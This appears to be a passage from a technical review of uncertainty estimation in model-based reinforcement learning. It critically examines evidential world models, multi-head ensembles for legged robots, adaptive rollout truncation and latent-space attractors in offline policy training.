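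That theorem concerns losses averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loss based on the mean prediction gives nearly the same result when evidence is plentiful. The approximation is weakest at low evidence, so the theorem doesn't establish how the Lucid model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### How far the Lucid model answers its critics

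Wen and colleagues accept that the prediction loss can't determine the evidence total. Their reply is that the data fix a minimum doubt and the regulariser adds only a small excess, which shrinks as the number of recorded transitions N grows. For each state-action pair, their proof minimises

N × prediction loss + β × cost of evidence

where β is the regulariser's weight. But the loss they actually train with includes the cost at every recorded transition, so for the same pair it becomes

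N × prediction loss + N × β × cost of evidence

Now N multiplies both terms, so it no longer affects the balance between them. If one pair occurs eight times and another occurs 8,000 times with the same proportions of outcomes, the same doubt minimises the loss for both. Bengs and colleagues had already pointed out that when every example carries its own prior, more data do not reduce the prior's influence. A pair that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, so the proof that its doubt is 1 does not apply to the trained network.

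Doubt about unfamiliar transitions therefore depends on how the network generalises. The regulariser may lower the logits in general, while the prediction loss raises them only for inputs that resemble the recordings. But the logits would have to fall well below 0 to produce much doubt. If all 32 logits are 0, the total evidence is 22 and the doubt is only 0.08. A doubt of 0.5 requires logits of about −2.7. Feature collapse could also give an unfamiliar input the same evidence as a familiar one.

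Low evidence can slow learning. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal in evidential models vanishes where evidence is zero, so they can't learn from the examples they most need. In the Lucid head, when a logit is near −2.7, the evidence changes by only about 6% as much as the logit does.

Experiments are a better answer to the critics than the theory is. In one training run on a simulated cheetah, doubt about one-step predictions fell from 0.194 after 48,000 environment steps to 0.093 after 180,000, while the average entropy of the predictions rose. The one-step error fell about 25-fold, so doubt fell with it, but not in proportion. Training updates presumably increased along with the data, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

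Jürgens and colleagues grant that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a correct ranking, which probably explains why evidential methods often detect such inputs well. Shen and colleagues recommend treating these methods as detectors, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning as a heuristic for the same reason. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, which is to check whether the reported variance matches the actual squared error of predictions drawn from the model's distribution. Wen and colleagues do not report this check.

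Shen and colleagues suggest training several models, then training one network to imitate the spread of their predictions. Their method detected unfamiliar images better than the standard evidential methods did. Imagined rollouts would take less computation than with an ensemble, but the method still requires training one.

### Multiplying trust along a rollout

The Lucid model converts doubt into trust, which is 1 when doubt is at its minimum of 0.01:

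τ = (1 − u)/(1 − 0.01)

Here u is the average doubt over the latent variables. The model multiplies the trust values along a rollout, because each prediction depends on the ones before it:

| Imagined step | Total evidence | Doubt | Trust in this step | Compounded trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 198 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

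If the fourth step had 198 units of evidence, compounded trust would stay at 0.46. The fourth prediction might be accurate for its starting state, but that state may be wrong.

The scale of the doubt matters because trust is multiplied across steps. Over 15 steps, a constant doubt of 0.02 leaves a compounded trust of 0.86, while a constant doubt of 0.05 leaves 0.54. This difference would not affect a method that only ranks transitions.

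Trust then changes the return used to train the policy and value function. Dreamer already mixes the imagined return with the value function's estimate. The Lucid version is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λτ)V + λτRₜ₊₁]

where V is the estimated value of the next imagined state, Rₜ₊₁ is the imagined return from that state, and λ is 0.95. This λ is a mixing weight, not MOPO's penalty weight. With τ = 1, the formula is the same as Dreamer's.

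Suppose V is 50 and the imagined return is 80. The ordinary formula values the future at 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 80, or 78.5. With the trust of 0.51 from the third step, this falls to 64.4 because V gets more weight and the imagined return gets less. The change helps only if V is more accurate than the imagined return.

### Doubt has to come before the error

Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the trust-weighted return. For a rollout of H steps, if the value function is already correct, then

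error ≤ δ₀ + γλC₁δ₁ + (γλ)²C₂δ₂ + … + (γλ)ᴴ⁻¹Cᴴ⁻¹δᴴ⁻¹

Here δⱼ is the largest one-step model error after j imagined steps, measured by its effect on value, and Cⱼ is the trust compounded over those j steps. Cⱼ doesn't include trust in the transition that produces δⱼ, so low trust in a transition reduces the effect of later errors but not the effect of that transition's own error.

In the three-step example with γ = 0.99, an error of 10 on the third transition contributes 8.0 to the bound, compared with 8.8 under the ordinary return. The same error on the fourth transition contributes 3.8 instead of 8.3, because the doubt of 0.5 on the third step reduces only the contributions of later errors. The doubt therefore does little to limit the error when a single bad transition sends the robot to an imagined state with a high value.

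When the value function is also wrong, relying on it more can loosen the bound. If its largest error is Δ, lowering trust in the model at one step tightens the bound only when the weighted average of later model errors exceeds (1 − γ)Δ. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 50, that average must exceed 0.5.

A second part of the theorem creates a bigger problem for offline learning. It implies that a value function trained on the trust-weighted return converges to the policy's value in the learned model, just as it would with the ordinary return. Wen and colleagues present this as a safety property because trust doesn't distort the learned value. But if the model predicts a false reward, that value includes it. In the earlier example, V could rise from 50 towards 80, and trust would then make little difference.

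In ordinary use, new observations may correct the model before this happens, but offline training has none. MOPO's penalty instead lowers the value that training converges to.

Trust has a stronger effect when the Lucid model compares courses of action. The model multiplies each imagined reward by the compounded trust, which is cautious only when rewards are positive. With a compounded trust of 0.46, a reward of −10 counts as −4.6, so a dangerous course can look better because the model is uncertain about it.

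### The rival readouts

Wen and colleagues compared the Lucid model with 17 readouts, using 11 in each of two tests. Some are computed directly from an existing prediction, such as its entropy or one minus its largest probability. Another applies the Lucid formula to an unmodified model, which shows how much depends on the new training method.

Other readouts are fitted to a trained model's features. Random network distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error tends to be small on inputs like those it trained on and larger elsewhere. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a latent state is from the training data, accounting for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

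The remaining readouts compare several predictions. Dropout, also used in models of legged robots, randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the prediction varies over 20 passes. A Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights and measures how much the prediction varies over 20 sets of weights drawn from it. The snapshot ensemble compares four versions of one model saved during training, and the deep ensemble compares three separately trained models.

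### Detecting a room missing from training

The tests use four base models: DreamerV3, the recurrent R2-Dreamer, and two transformer models, EMERALD and OC-STORM. In the first test, each model learned a first-person maze with one room sealed off. Wen and colleagues then opened the room and followed the same routes through the old and new mazes. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs. This is the probability that a frame from the new room receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar frame, and guessing gives 0.5.

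| Base model | Lucid | Same formula, unmodified model | Entropy | Random network distillation | Disagreement of five transition heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The deep ensemble, tested only on DreamerV3, scored 0.21. The Lucid model had the highest score on all four base models. The same formula scored low on two unmodified models, so the formula alone is not enough for a high score.

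On DreamerV3, the error in reconstructing the current image scored 0.06, so it separated the rooms almost perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing the ranking would give 0.94, but nobody could know in advance to do that, so the error is no use as an alarm. The result still suggests that the new room's images differ from the others in some simple way, such as being easier to reconstruct. The Lucid score may partly reflect such a difference instead of missing experience, and one maze is not enough to rule that out.

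This test also measures doubt after the agent has seen the new image, whereas an imagined rollout receives no images. The Lucid model adds evidence from each image to the evidence behind its prediction, so an observation can never raise doubt. If the prediction has ten units of evidence for one class and the image adds ten for another, doubt falls from 0.17 to 0.09 even though the image contradicts the prediction. Doubt can still be higher in the new room than in familiar ones if the new room's images supply less evidence.

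### Responding to random actions

The second test is closer to policy optimisation because it measures uncertainty inside imagined rollouts. Wen and colleagues replaced the agent's actions with random ones and divided the readout under random actions by its value under the original actions. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means the readout did not change. Walker, cheetah and pendulum are simulated control tasks, and the best competing readout can differ between them.

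| Base model | Walker, Lucid | Walker, best rival | Cheetah, Lucid | Cheetah, best rival | Pendulum, Lucid | Pendulum, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 2.33 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| R2-Dreamer | 3.11 | 2.45 | 2.76 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| EMERALD | 3.13 | 2.08 | 3.67 | 2.58 | 2.06 | 1.87 |
| OC-STORM | 5.62 | 4.37 | 4.30 | 2.95 | 2.29 | 1.27 |

The Lucid model also led on Crafter, an open-world survival game, though on R2-Dreamer its lift was 1.15 and the Laplace approximation's was 1.14.

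Lift is a poor way to compare readouts with different scales. If doubt rises from 0.02 to 0.06, its lift is 3. Another readout that rises from 5 to 6 with almost no noise has a lift of only 1.2, but it can separate the two kinds of rollout perfectly. The Lucid model clearly responds to random actions, but the table doesn't show that it detects them more reliably than the alternatives do.

Random actions are also less likely than an optimised policy to exploit the model's errors. The Lucid tests don't include a policy trained to exploit the model. Doubt could become less reliable under such a policy, as happened on HalfCheetah with the ensemble signals that Lu and colleagues tested. In latent models, rollouts may also return to familiar latent states while remaining wrong.

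### Removing unreliable imagined steps

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues measured prediction error directly. They started 15-step rollouts from 480 real states and discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust. On cheetah with camera images, this reduced the average error of the remaining steps by 31.5% when they used compounded trust to choose which steps to discard, and by 18.7% when they used the doubt of a single step.

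However, later predictions are usually worse, and on the three control tasks in the main test, discarding the deepest steps worked about as well as ranking by trust. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking separately at each depth. Over ten runs on four tasks, compounded trust removed 11.0% of the error, compared with 6.8% for single-step doubt and 3.6% for entropy. Trust therefore provides some information beyond the number of steps, and compounding it helps. But this comparison leaves out ensembles, dropout and Mahalanobis distance, so it doesn't show whether the Lucid model tracks error better than those methods.

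Doubt may also give early warning of falls. It crossed an alarm threshold a median of four steps before each of 20 consecutive falls by the simulated cheetah, while the entropy of the same predictions raised no alarm. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the doubt alarm went off without a fall, so it is hard to judge how useful it would be in practice.

### What changes when an agent acts on trust

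In the maze demonstration, the agent had to find a piece of armour outside a dead end. Wen and colleagues repainted the deep half of the dead end without moving any walls, then ran the same policy twice from the same random seed. In one run, the agent turned around whenever doubt stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. It left the dead end after 24 steps and reached the armour after 190. Without this rule, it left after 262 steps and reached the armour after 362.

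This is a single demonstration, and the setting was favourable because the unfamiliar paint happened to mark a place the agent needed to leave. If the armour had been at the end of the repainted passage, the same rule could have kept the agent away from it. Across the two altered maps, 143 of 145 turns happened in changed rooms, so the alarm was selective, but that doesn't mean turning around was always the right decision.

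The Crafter results are more relevant to learned policies. At every step, an agent simulated eight possible futures and chose one by its predicted score. Weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 seeds. The difference was small but statistically significant.

Training with the Lucid method had a much larger effect. The agent reached an evaluation return of 8 after 350,000 steps, while ordinary DreamerV3 needed 960,000. Its final Crafter score, which combines success rates on 22 achievements, was 15.6%, compared with 9.0% for DreamerV3. The reported intervals cover variation between test episodes, not between training runs. The Lucid agent also has a different prediction head, a different way of incorporating observations and an extra loss term, so trust-weighted returns may not be responsible for the gain.

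On walker, the return stayed between 924 and 949 as the regulariser's weight varied from 0.0003 to 0.01. The method may be robust to the weight, or doubt may have little effect on learning this task. Wen and colleagues don't show how the weight affects doubt, which is what the critics' argument concerns.

All of these agents could collect new experience. None of the experiments trains a policy entirely from fixed recordings or compares its imagined return with its real return. The legged-robot experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* did both. Given what the value function converges to, trust-weighted returns alone would probably not stop a policy from exploiting model errors in such a test. Subtracting the doubt from the reward, as MOPO does with its own uncertainty estimate, would be more promising offline.

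## Dropout and multiple output heads in models of legged robots

Two linked studies of walking robots train policies only from recorded data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, Li, Krause and Hutter put five small output heads on one shared network, penalise their disagreement, and run the resulting policies on two physical robots. The second study, from September 2026, uses either such heads or random dropout to set how many steps ahead the model predicts during its own training.

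### Five heads on one recurrent network

The model, RWM-U, is an uncertainty-aware version of an earlier Robotic World Model from the same laboratory. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, the state consists of 45 numbers describing the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and each joint's angle, speed and torque. The action is a target position for every joint, sent 50 times a second. For the humanoid Unitree G1, the state has 96 numbers and the action has 29.

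A GRU, the same type of recurrent network as in the any-step models, takes the last 32 states and actions and compresses them into a memory. Each of the five heads uses this memory to predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The average of the five means becomes the next imagined state, and their spread is the uncertainty signal. During training, the model predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs, so it learns to handle inputs that contain its own errors.

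For ANYmal D, the model has 1.4 million parameters with one head and 2.0 million with five. An ensemble of five separate models would have about 7.1 million. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured the time per step on a laptop processor and found that five heads roughly doubled it, from 0.95 to 1.8 milliseconds.

The drawback is that the heads can disagree only about information in the shared memory. If the GRU produces the same memory for a dry floor and an icy one, all five heads may confidently predict normal walking on ice, which is the feature collapse problem again. Li and colleagues also describe the heads as a bootstrap ensemble, in which each head trains on its own resampled data, but Singh found no resampling in the offline training path of the released code.

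Singh retrained the model to measure how much sharing a network between heads worsens the uncertainty estimates. With five heads on a shared network, the squared one-step error on held-out recordings was 7.6 times what the spread of their predictions implied, compared with 2.6 times for five separately trained networks. The separate networks have 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

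### What the disagreement measures after many steps

Li and colleagues' method feeds the heads' average prediction back into the single memory, so at step 100 all five heads receive the same imagined history. Their spread therefore reflects uncertainty about only the next step. It can rise along a rollout because the history becomes unfamiliar, but it doesn't add up past errors, although Li and colleagues describe the uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons".

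Suppose the heads predict that a robot moves forward by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 cm per step, and it really moves 1.3 cm. After 100 steps, the imagined robot has moved 100 cm and the real one 130 cm, but the spread of the heads' predictions is still only 0.14 cm. If each head continued from its own predictions, the five distances would range from 80 to 120 cm, with a spread of 14 cm.

Singh made this change to the released ANYmal D model in a test that followed the release's evaluation procedure. With the average fed back, only 4.6% of the true values at a 100-step horizon were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. Separate rollouts raised the share to 33%. Singh did not test the method used in the released policy training code, which feeds back one head's prediction for each imagined robot.

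A penalty like MOPO's needs to cover only the one-step error at each imagined state, so it isn't necessarily a problem if the spread doesn't accumulate past errors. But even at one step, the spread needed to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68% of the true values.

The disagreement was much better at ranking errors. Li and colleagues plot it rising with the error but report no correlation coefficient. Singh measured a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts, using 20 separate stretches of simulated walking that the model may have seen in training. Error and disagreement both tend to grow with the number of steps, but disagreement ranked the errors better than a step counter did. When Singh controlled for both the rollout and the step number, the linear correlation was 0.39. Disagreement is therefore better at identifying bad rollouts than bad moments within a rollout. All of these rollouts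 replayed recorded actions, so no policy was being optimised against the model.

The variance that each head predicts is of no use here. The released code draws a sample from the predicted distribution and trains on its squared error. If the mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the true value is y, the average loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation σ is 0, however random the robot's behaviour is. In the released model, the one-step error was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation. Li and colleagues interpret the low variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but this loss would produce a low variance anyway. The policy never uses the predicted variance, so the mistake doesn't affect the penalty.

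### Why an on-policy optimiser

MOPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores transitions from earlier policies and reuses them to learn a Q-function. Li and colleagues replace SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and call the result MOPO-PPO. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from rollouts of the current policy and then discards them. It also limits how far each update can move the policy.

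Discarding data is wasteful on a real robot, but a world model can easily generate new rollouts. For each update, 4,096 imagined robots each walk for 100 steps, or two seconds, which adds up to about a billion steps over 2,500 updates.

Li and colleagues chose PPO mainly because it has a better record on legged robots. They argue that off-policy value functions are hard to stabilise across thousands of simulated robots and tend to overfit a narrow range of states. The longer rollouts may also reduce the edge-of-reach problem, because discounting shrinks any error in the final state's value. With γ = 0.99, 37% of that error remains after 100 steps.

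The case against SAC has since weakened. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) got SAC to match PPO on seven simulated legged robots by setting action limits from each joint's range, starting with less random actions, no longer treating time limits as failures, and using multi-step returns. This suggests that poor SAC scores can come from fixable details, though the result may not carry over to offline training because those policies learned online in a simulator.

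This affects how to read the baselines, which combine the following parts:

| Method | Model | Uncertainty penalty | Optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPO | Original, without uncertainty | No | SAC |
| MBPO-PPO | Original, without uncertainty | No | PPO |
| MOPO | Five heads | Yes | SAC |
| MOPO-PPO | Five heads | Yes | PPO |

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared these methods and CQL, a model-free offline method, on reaching with a robot arm and following velocity commands with ANYmal D and the G1. MOPO-PPO did best overall, with its largest lead in walking. The SAC methods did reasonably well with the arm but poorly at walking, even with the penalty, so MOPO-PPO's lead over MOPO is better evidence about the optimiser than about the uncertainty signal. The comparison with MBPO-PPO is more relevant to the signal, but those two methods differ in both the model and the penalty.

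### The penalty weight, in simulation and on hardware

Varying λ isolates the penalty's effect better because the model stays the same. In simulation, a λ of 1 avoided the exploitation seen at 0.5 or less, while at 2 or more the robots mostly stood still or made small, ineffective movements.

The same pattern appeared on the physical ANYmal D and G1. With λ = 0.2, the robots walked unstably and collided often despite high imagined rewards. With λ = 1 they walked stably, and with λ = 2 they barely moved. The usable range is therefore fairly narrow, and the paper gives no method for finding it from recorded data.

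The right value of λ may not carry over to another model with the same architecture. The heads disagreed by 0.46 on average while a competent policy walked inside the released model. In new five-headed models that Singh trained on simulated data, the average was between 1.08 and 2.04. In the new model trained on six million transitions, the same λ led the policy to end its imagined episodes almost immediately.

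The reward weights suggest why. The two rewards for following the commanded velocity add up to at most 1.5 per step. If the penalty is on the same scale, a disagreement of 0.46 leaves up to 1.04 per step, so the robot can still gain reward by walking. A disagreement of 2.04 would leave at most −0.54 per step, so the best policy would be to fall over at once.

The paper defines the penalty as a variance, but the code uses a standard deviation, and the first author confirmed to Singh that the code is correct. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 in the code but 0.01 by the paper's formula.

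### One hour of real walking

Li and colleagues collected about an hour of data, roughly 200,000 transitions, on the physical ANYmal D. An existing policy walked the robot around a rectangular area, following randomly chosen velocity commands. Before each command, the program predicted where the robot would end up and drew a new command if that point was outside the boundary. After several failed draws, it sent the robot back towards the centre. An operator could move the boundary with a joystick when the position estimate drifted.

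They then trained policies on different mixtures of simulated and real data and tested them on the robot:

| Training data or policy | Score on the robot |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
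| Model-free policy trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture is still 80% simulated. It performs slightly better than the ordinary simulator-trained policy and clearly better than the policy that collected the data. At 50 steps a second, the last two mixtures would need more than two and more than three hours of real walking, respectively, and the paper doesn't explain where the extra data came from.

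Replacing more of the simulated data with real recordings made the policies worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the real recordings lacked risky behaviour such as falls, which the simulated data contained because they came from a policy that was still learning. Singh's experiments support this explanation. Models trained on 10,000 recorded steps without a fall almost never predicted one, and policies trained inside them fell in every test in a physics simulator. Adding five heads and the penalty didn't solve the problem, since one of the two policies trained that way stood still and the other fell every time.

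### Ending training rollouts when the heads disagree

Early in training, a model's predictions are poor, so the later steps of a long training rollout add computation and can disrupt learning. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) end each training rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high. Unlike the imagined rollouts that later train a policy, these rollouts follow recorded actions and have known outcomes.

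Training starts with 50 rounds of one-step prediction, in which each of the five heads uses its own resampled data, and then 10 rounds of 32-step prediction. The threshold is the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of this warm-up, averaged over several runs. It was 0.0808 for ANYmal D and 0.1332 for Ant, a simpler simulated robot. After the warm-up, each batch of rollouts runs for at least four steps, then stops when its average disagreement reaches the threshold or when it reaches 32 steps. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts get longer.

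Zymla and colleagues also tried thresholds based on disagreement four, six and eight steps ahead, which were 0.1062, 0.1216 and 0.1331 for ANYmal D. These allowed longer rollouts earlier but did not make the model more accurate.

The next table shows the results for ANYmal D, using about six million simulated transitions. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the data. For the fixed 8-step and adaptive models, the last two columns give the training needed to match the final accuracy of the fixed 32-step model. For the other two models, they give the training needed to converge.

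| Training method | 32-step error | 160-step error | Rollout steps | Compute (10¹⁵ operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 | 60.2 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 | 21.4 |
| RWM-U, reimplemented | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 | 90.6 |
| Adaptive, five heads | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 | 18.0 |

The adaptive method used 72% fewer rollout steps than always predicting 32 steps, but the fixed 8-step method used 66% fewer and had the lowest 32-step error. The adaptive method's main advantage is at 160 steps.

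Zymla and colleagues illustrate this advantage by drawing the robot's predicted pose during one held-out rollout. Both models stayed close to the recorded motion for 32 steps. By step 96, the robot predicted by the fixed 8-step model had collapsed, while the adaptive model's pose stayed coherent through step 160, with joint errors of about 0.08 radians, or 4.6 degrees. This is a single example, and on average the fixed 8-step model's 160-step error is only 18% higher than the adaptive model's.

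The comparison with RWM-U also needs care. Zymla and colleagues train on windows with 32 future steps and cite RWM-U for this choice, but Li and colleagues list a training horizon of eight. The fixed 8-step baseline is therefore closer to the published method in training horizon than the row labelled RWM-U.

Zymla and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty signal was needed. They recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and used them as a fixed schedule for a new model, ignoring the new model's disagreement. Accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them. The uncertainty signal produced a good schedule automatically, but they didn't compare it with a simple hand-made schedule that grows from 4 to 32 steps.

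### Dropout as the stopping signal

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one output head. Here, its uncertainty estimate is the variance across ten random forward passes at each step. Its inventors presented the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but the scale of the estimate depends heavily on the dropout rate p, the probability of switching off a unit.

This is easy to see for an output that adds up contributions c₁, c₂, … from the units in one layer. Dropout removes each contribution with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. The variance between passes is then

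p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The first factor is 0.11 for p = 0.1 and 4 for p = 0.8. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the variance only by changing the contributions. The variance rises in an unfamiliar state if the contributions get larger, which is not guaranteed.

In Zymla and colleagues' experiments, the threshold two steps ahead was 0.0828 for p = 0.1, 0.1790 for p = 0.4 and 0.3847 for p = 0.8. At the two lower rates, the uncertainty never fell far enough below the threshold, so the rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum and long predictions were poor. At p = 0.8, the rollouts lengthened, but the model was only slightly better than a dropout model trained on 32 steps throughout, and less accurate than the model with five heads.

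Dropout should take more compute than the five small heads, because it needs ten passes at every step instead of one, and Zymla and colleagues enlarged its single head to match the capacity of all five. The paper doesn't report dropout's total compute, though. The results suggest that dropout is a poor way to control training length, but they don't show how well it would work as a reward penalty, because the paper doesn't report how well either signal ranks prediction errors.

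### Better predictions without better policies

Zymla and colleagues then trained policies with MOPO-PPO in both the adaptive and the fixed-horizon model. With either model, a stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward but narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward. The policies from the two models did not clearly differ.

The difference in accuracy may have been too small. The adaptive model's 160-step error was about 9% lower than the error of the model trained on 32 steps throughout, and both errors were measured using recorded actions. A new policy visits different states, where the adaptive model may have no advantage. λ may also have mattered more than the choice of model.

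Singh found a starker mismatch by fine-tuning the released RWM-U model on data from the physics simulator later used to test the policies. All 18 fine-tuned copies predicted this simulator better than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. Twenty training updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. Only two copies improved at 100 steps, so fine-tuning improved short-range accuracy partly by reducing long-range accuracy. But the 100-step error didn't clearly predict which copies would produce walking policies either, with a rank correlation of 0.16 and a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

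Running a policy already known to walk inside the model gave a better predictor. Both the policy's tracking reward and the heads' disagreement in this test had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with walking performance. One possible reason is that Singh kept λ fixed, so a copy whose heads disagree more penalises walking more heavily, even if its predictions are better. Retuning λ for each copy, which Singh did not do, would test this explanation and might eliminate some of the 13 failures. All of the copies also descend from one model, so the high correlations may partly reflect how far fine-tuning had moved each copy from the original.

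### What walking on hardware can show

A physical robot is a stricter test than D4RL because the policy has to handle real motors, delays and contacts. If a policy's high imagined return had come mostly from model errors, the robot would probably not have walked. Li and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that their final policies did not badly exploit the model.

The comparison between λ values shows that penalising disagreement helped, but it gives less evidence about why. A penalty based on distance from the data, or one that kept the policy close to recorded behaviour, might have worked as well, and Li and colleagues tested no other signal on the robots. They also don't report the number of trials or falls at each λ. They give hardware scores only for ANYmal D, so the evidence from the G1 is qualitative.

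Policies trained without any uncertainty penalty can also walk on hardware. Heyrman and Hutter (2026), in *Terrain-Grounded Imagination*, trained a G1 policy in a deterministic world model and ran it on the physical robot. They kept collecting new data from a simulator during training, which could correct the model wherever the policy exploited it. Similarly, *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* pretrained a world model on recordings from a real robot but then continued training online. An uncertainty signal matters more in the fully offline setting, where no new data can correct the model.

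Neither follow-up study has repeated the hardware result. Singh had no robot, and Zymla and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation. They also found that the released RWM-U model did no better on their ANYmal D data than a baseline that always predicts the average state.

*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) provides more direct hardware evidence about an uncertainty signal. It uses random passes through a network to estimate uncertainty about where a four-legged robot's feet will land, and this uncertainty correlated with the actual foothold error in simulated and real-world experiments. But the robot used the estimate to choose between paths, so the estimate wasn't tested on a policy optimised over a billion imagined steps, which could learn to exploit places where the estimate is too low. An equivalent test for RWM-U would run the λ = 0.2 policies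 on the robot, compare the model's predictions with the measured motion, and check whether the heads disagreed where the predictions failed.

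## Image-based models whose uncertainty fell while their errors grew

Singh found that disagreement ranked the errors of 100-step rollouts well on a legged robot whose state is 45 measured numbers. Models that work from camera images predict latent states instead, where mistakes are harder to notice because a latent state can look ordinary while describing something that isn't happening. In two experiments from 2026, ensemble disagreement in such models fell while physical error grew. In one, this happened because imagined rollouts departed from reality but stayed among familiar latent states. In the other, it happened because the world changed in a way that the model's predictions did not account for. Both problems can also affect uncertainty signals from a single model.

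### Rollouts with and without new images

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of recurrent world model that Dreamer uses on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. They trained one version with continuous latent states and one with categorical latent states, each five times per task, and the two versions behaved similarly.

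At each step, such a model predicts the next latent state and then corrects it if a new image is available. A prior rollout skips the corrections, so for 50 steps the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, much as it does when Dreamer trains a policy. A posterior-informed rollout starts each one-step prediction from a latent state already corrected with the latest image, which keeps errors from building up.

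To measure uncertainty, Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks on the current latent state and action to predict, according to the paper's appendix, only the part of the next latent state that serves as memory. In the standard design, the world model computes its next memory from the current latent state and action, without a new image. If that holds here, the ensemble learns to imitate the world model's own computation, and its disagreement shows how familiar a latent state and action are, not whether the real robot would move as predicted.

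Latent states have no physical units, so Berger and colleagues added a decoder that converts them into the positions and angles of the robot's body. Dreamer's policies performed about as well with the decoder as without it. For each training run, the researchers started rollouts from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the predicted body positions and those in the simulator.

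### Low uncertainty and rewards that were too high

In prior rollouts, physical error grew whether the starting state was familiar or unfamiliar. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same level. Posterior-informed rollouts stayed accurate from familiar states and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones, as new images corrected the model.

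Some of that fall is probably a selection effect, because states that follow one chosen for its extreme disagreement will tend to have less disagreement, whatever the model does. The rollouts from familiar states are better evidence, because their errors grew for 50 steps without a matching rise in disagreement.

Prior rollouts also predicted consistently higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, while posterior-informed rollouts predicted rewards accurately. This gap differs somewhat from the gap between a policy's imagined and real return, because the simulator replayed actions that the policy had chosen for imagined states. A cheetah that had begun to stumble still received the actions chosen for one running normally, whereas a policy that observed the stumble might have recovered. A perfect model would show no gap in this test, so the gap does reflect model errors,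 but replaying actions without feedback probably makes those errors look larger.

Berger and colleagues attribute the results to an attractor, a region of latent space towards which predictions drift. They compressed the latent states to two dimensions and plotted the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states moved back towards frequently visited paths. In a similar plot for an ensemble that predicts a cheetah's joint angles and velocities, the rollout became unstable instead. If the frequently visited paths are those of a competent policy, they also have high rewards, which would explain the optimism.

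The evidence for the attractor is partly qualitative, as they acknowledge. The plots show selected rollouts from the best training run for each task, and the comparison model comes from a different simulated cheetah. The policy also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a good policy steers a real robot back to its normal gait. The model's return to familiar states is therefore a mistake only if the real robot does not return to them too.

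### What a penalty would have to catch

An uncertainty penalty may still work despite these results. A penalty like MOPO's only has to cover one-step errors, so its success depends on how high disagreement is on the steps where the model's predictions are wrong.

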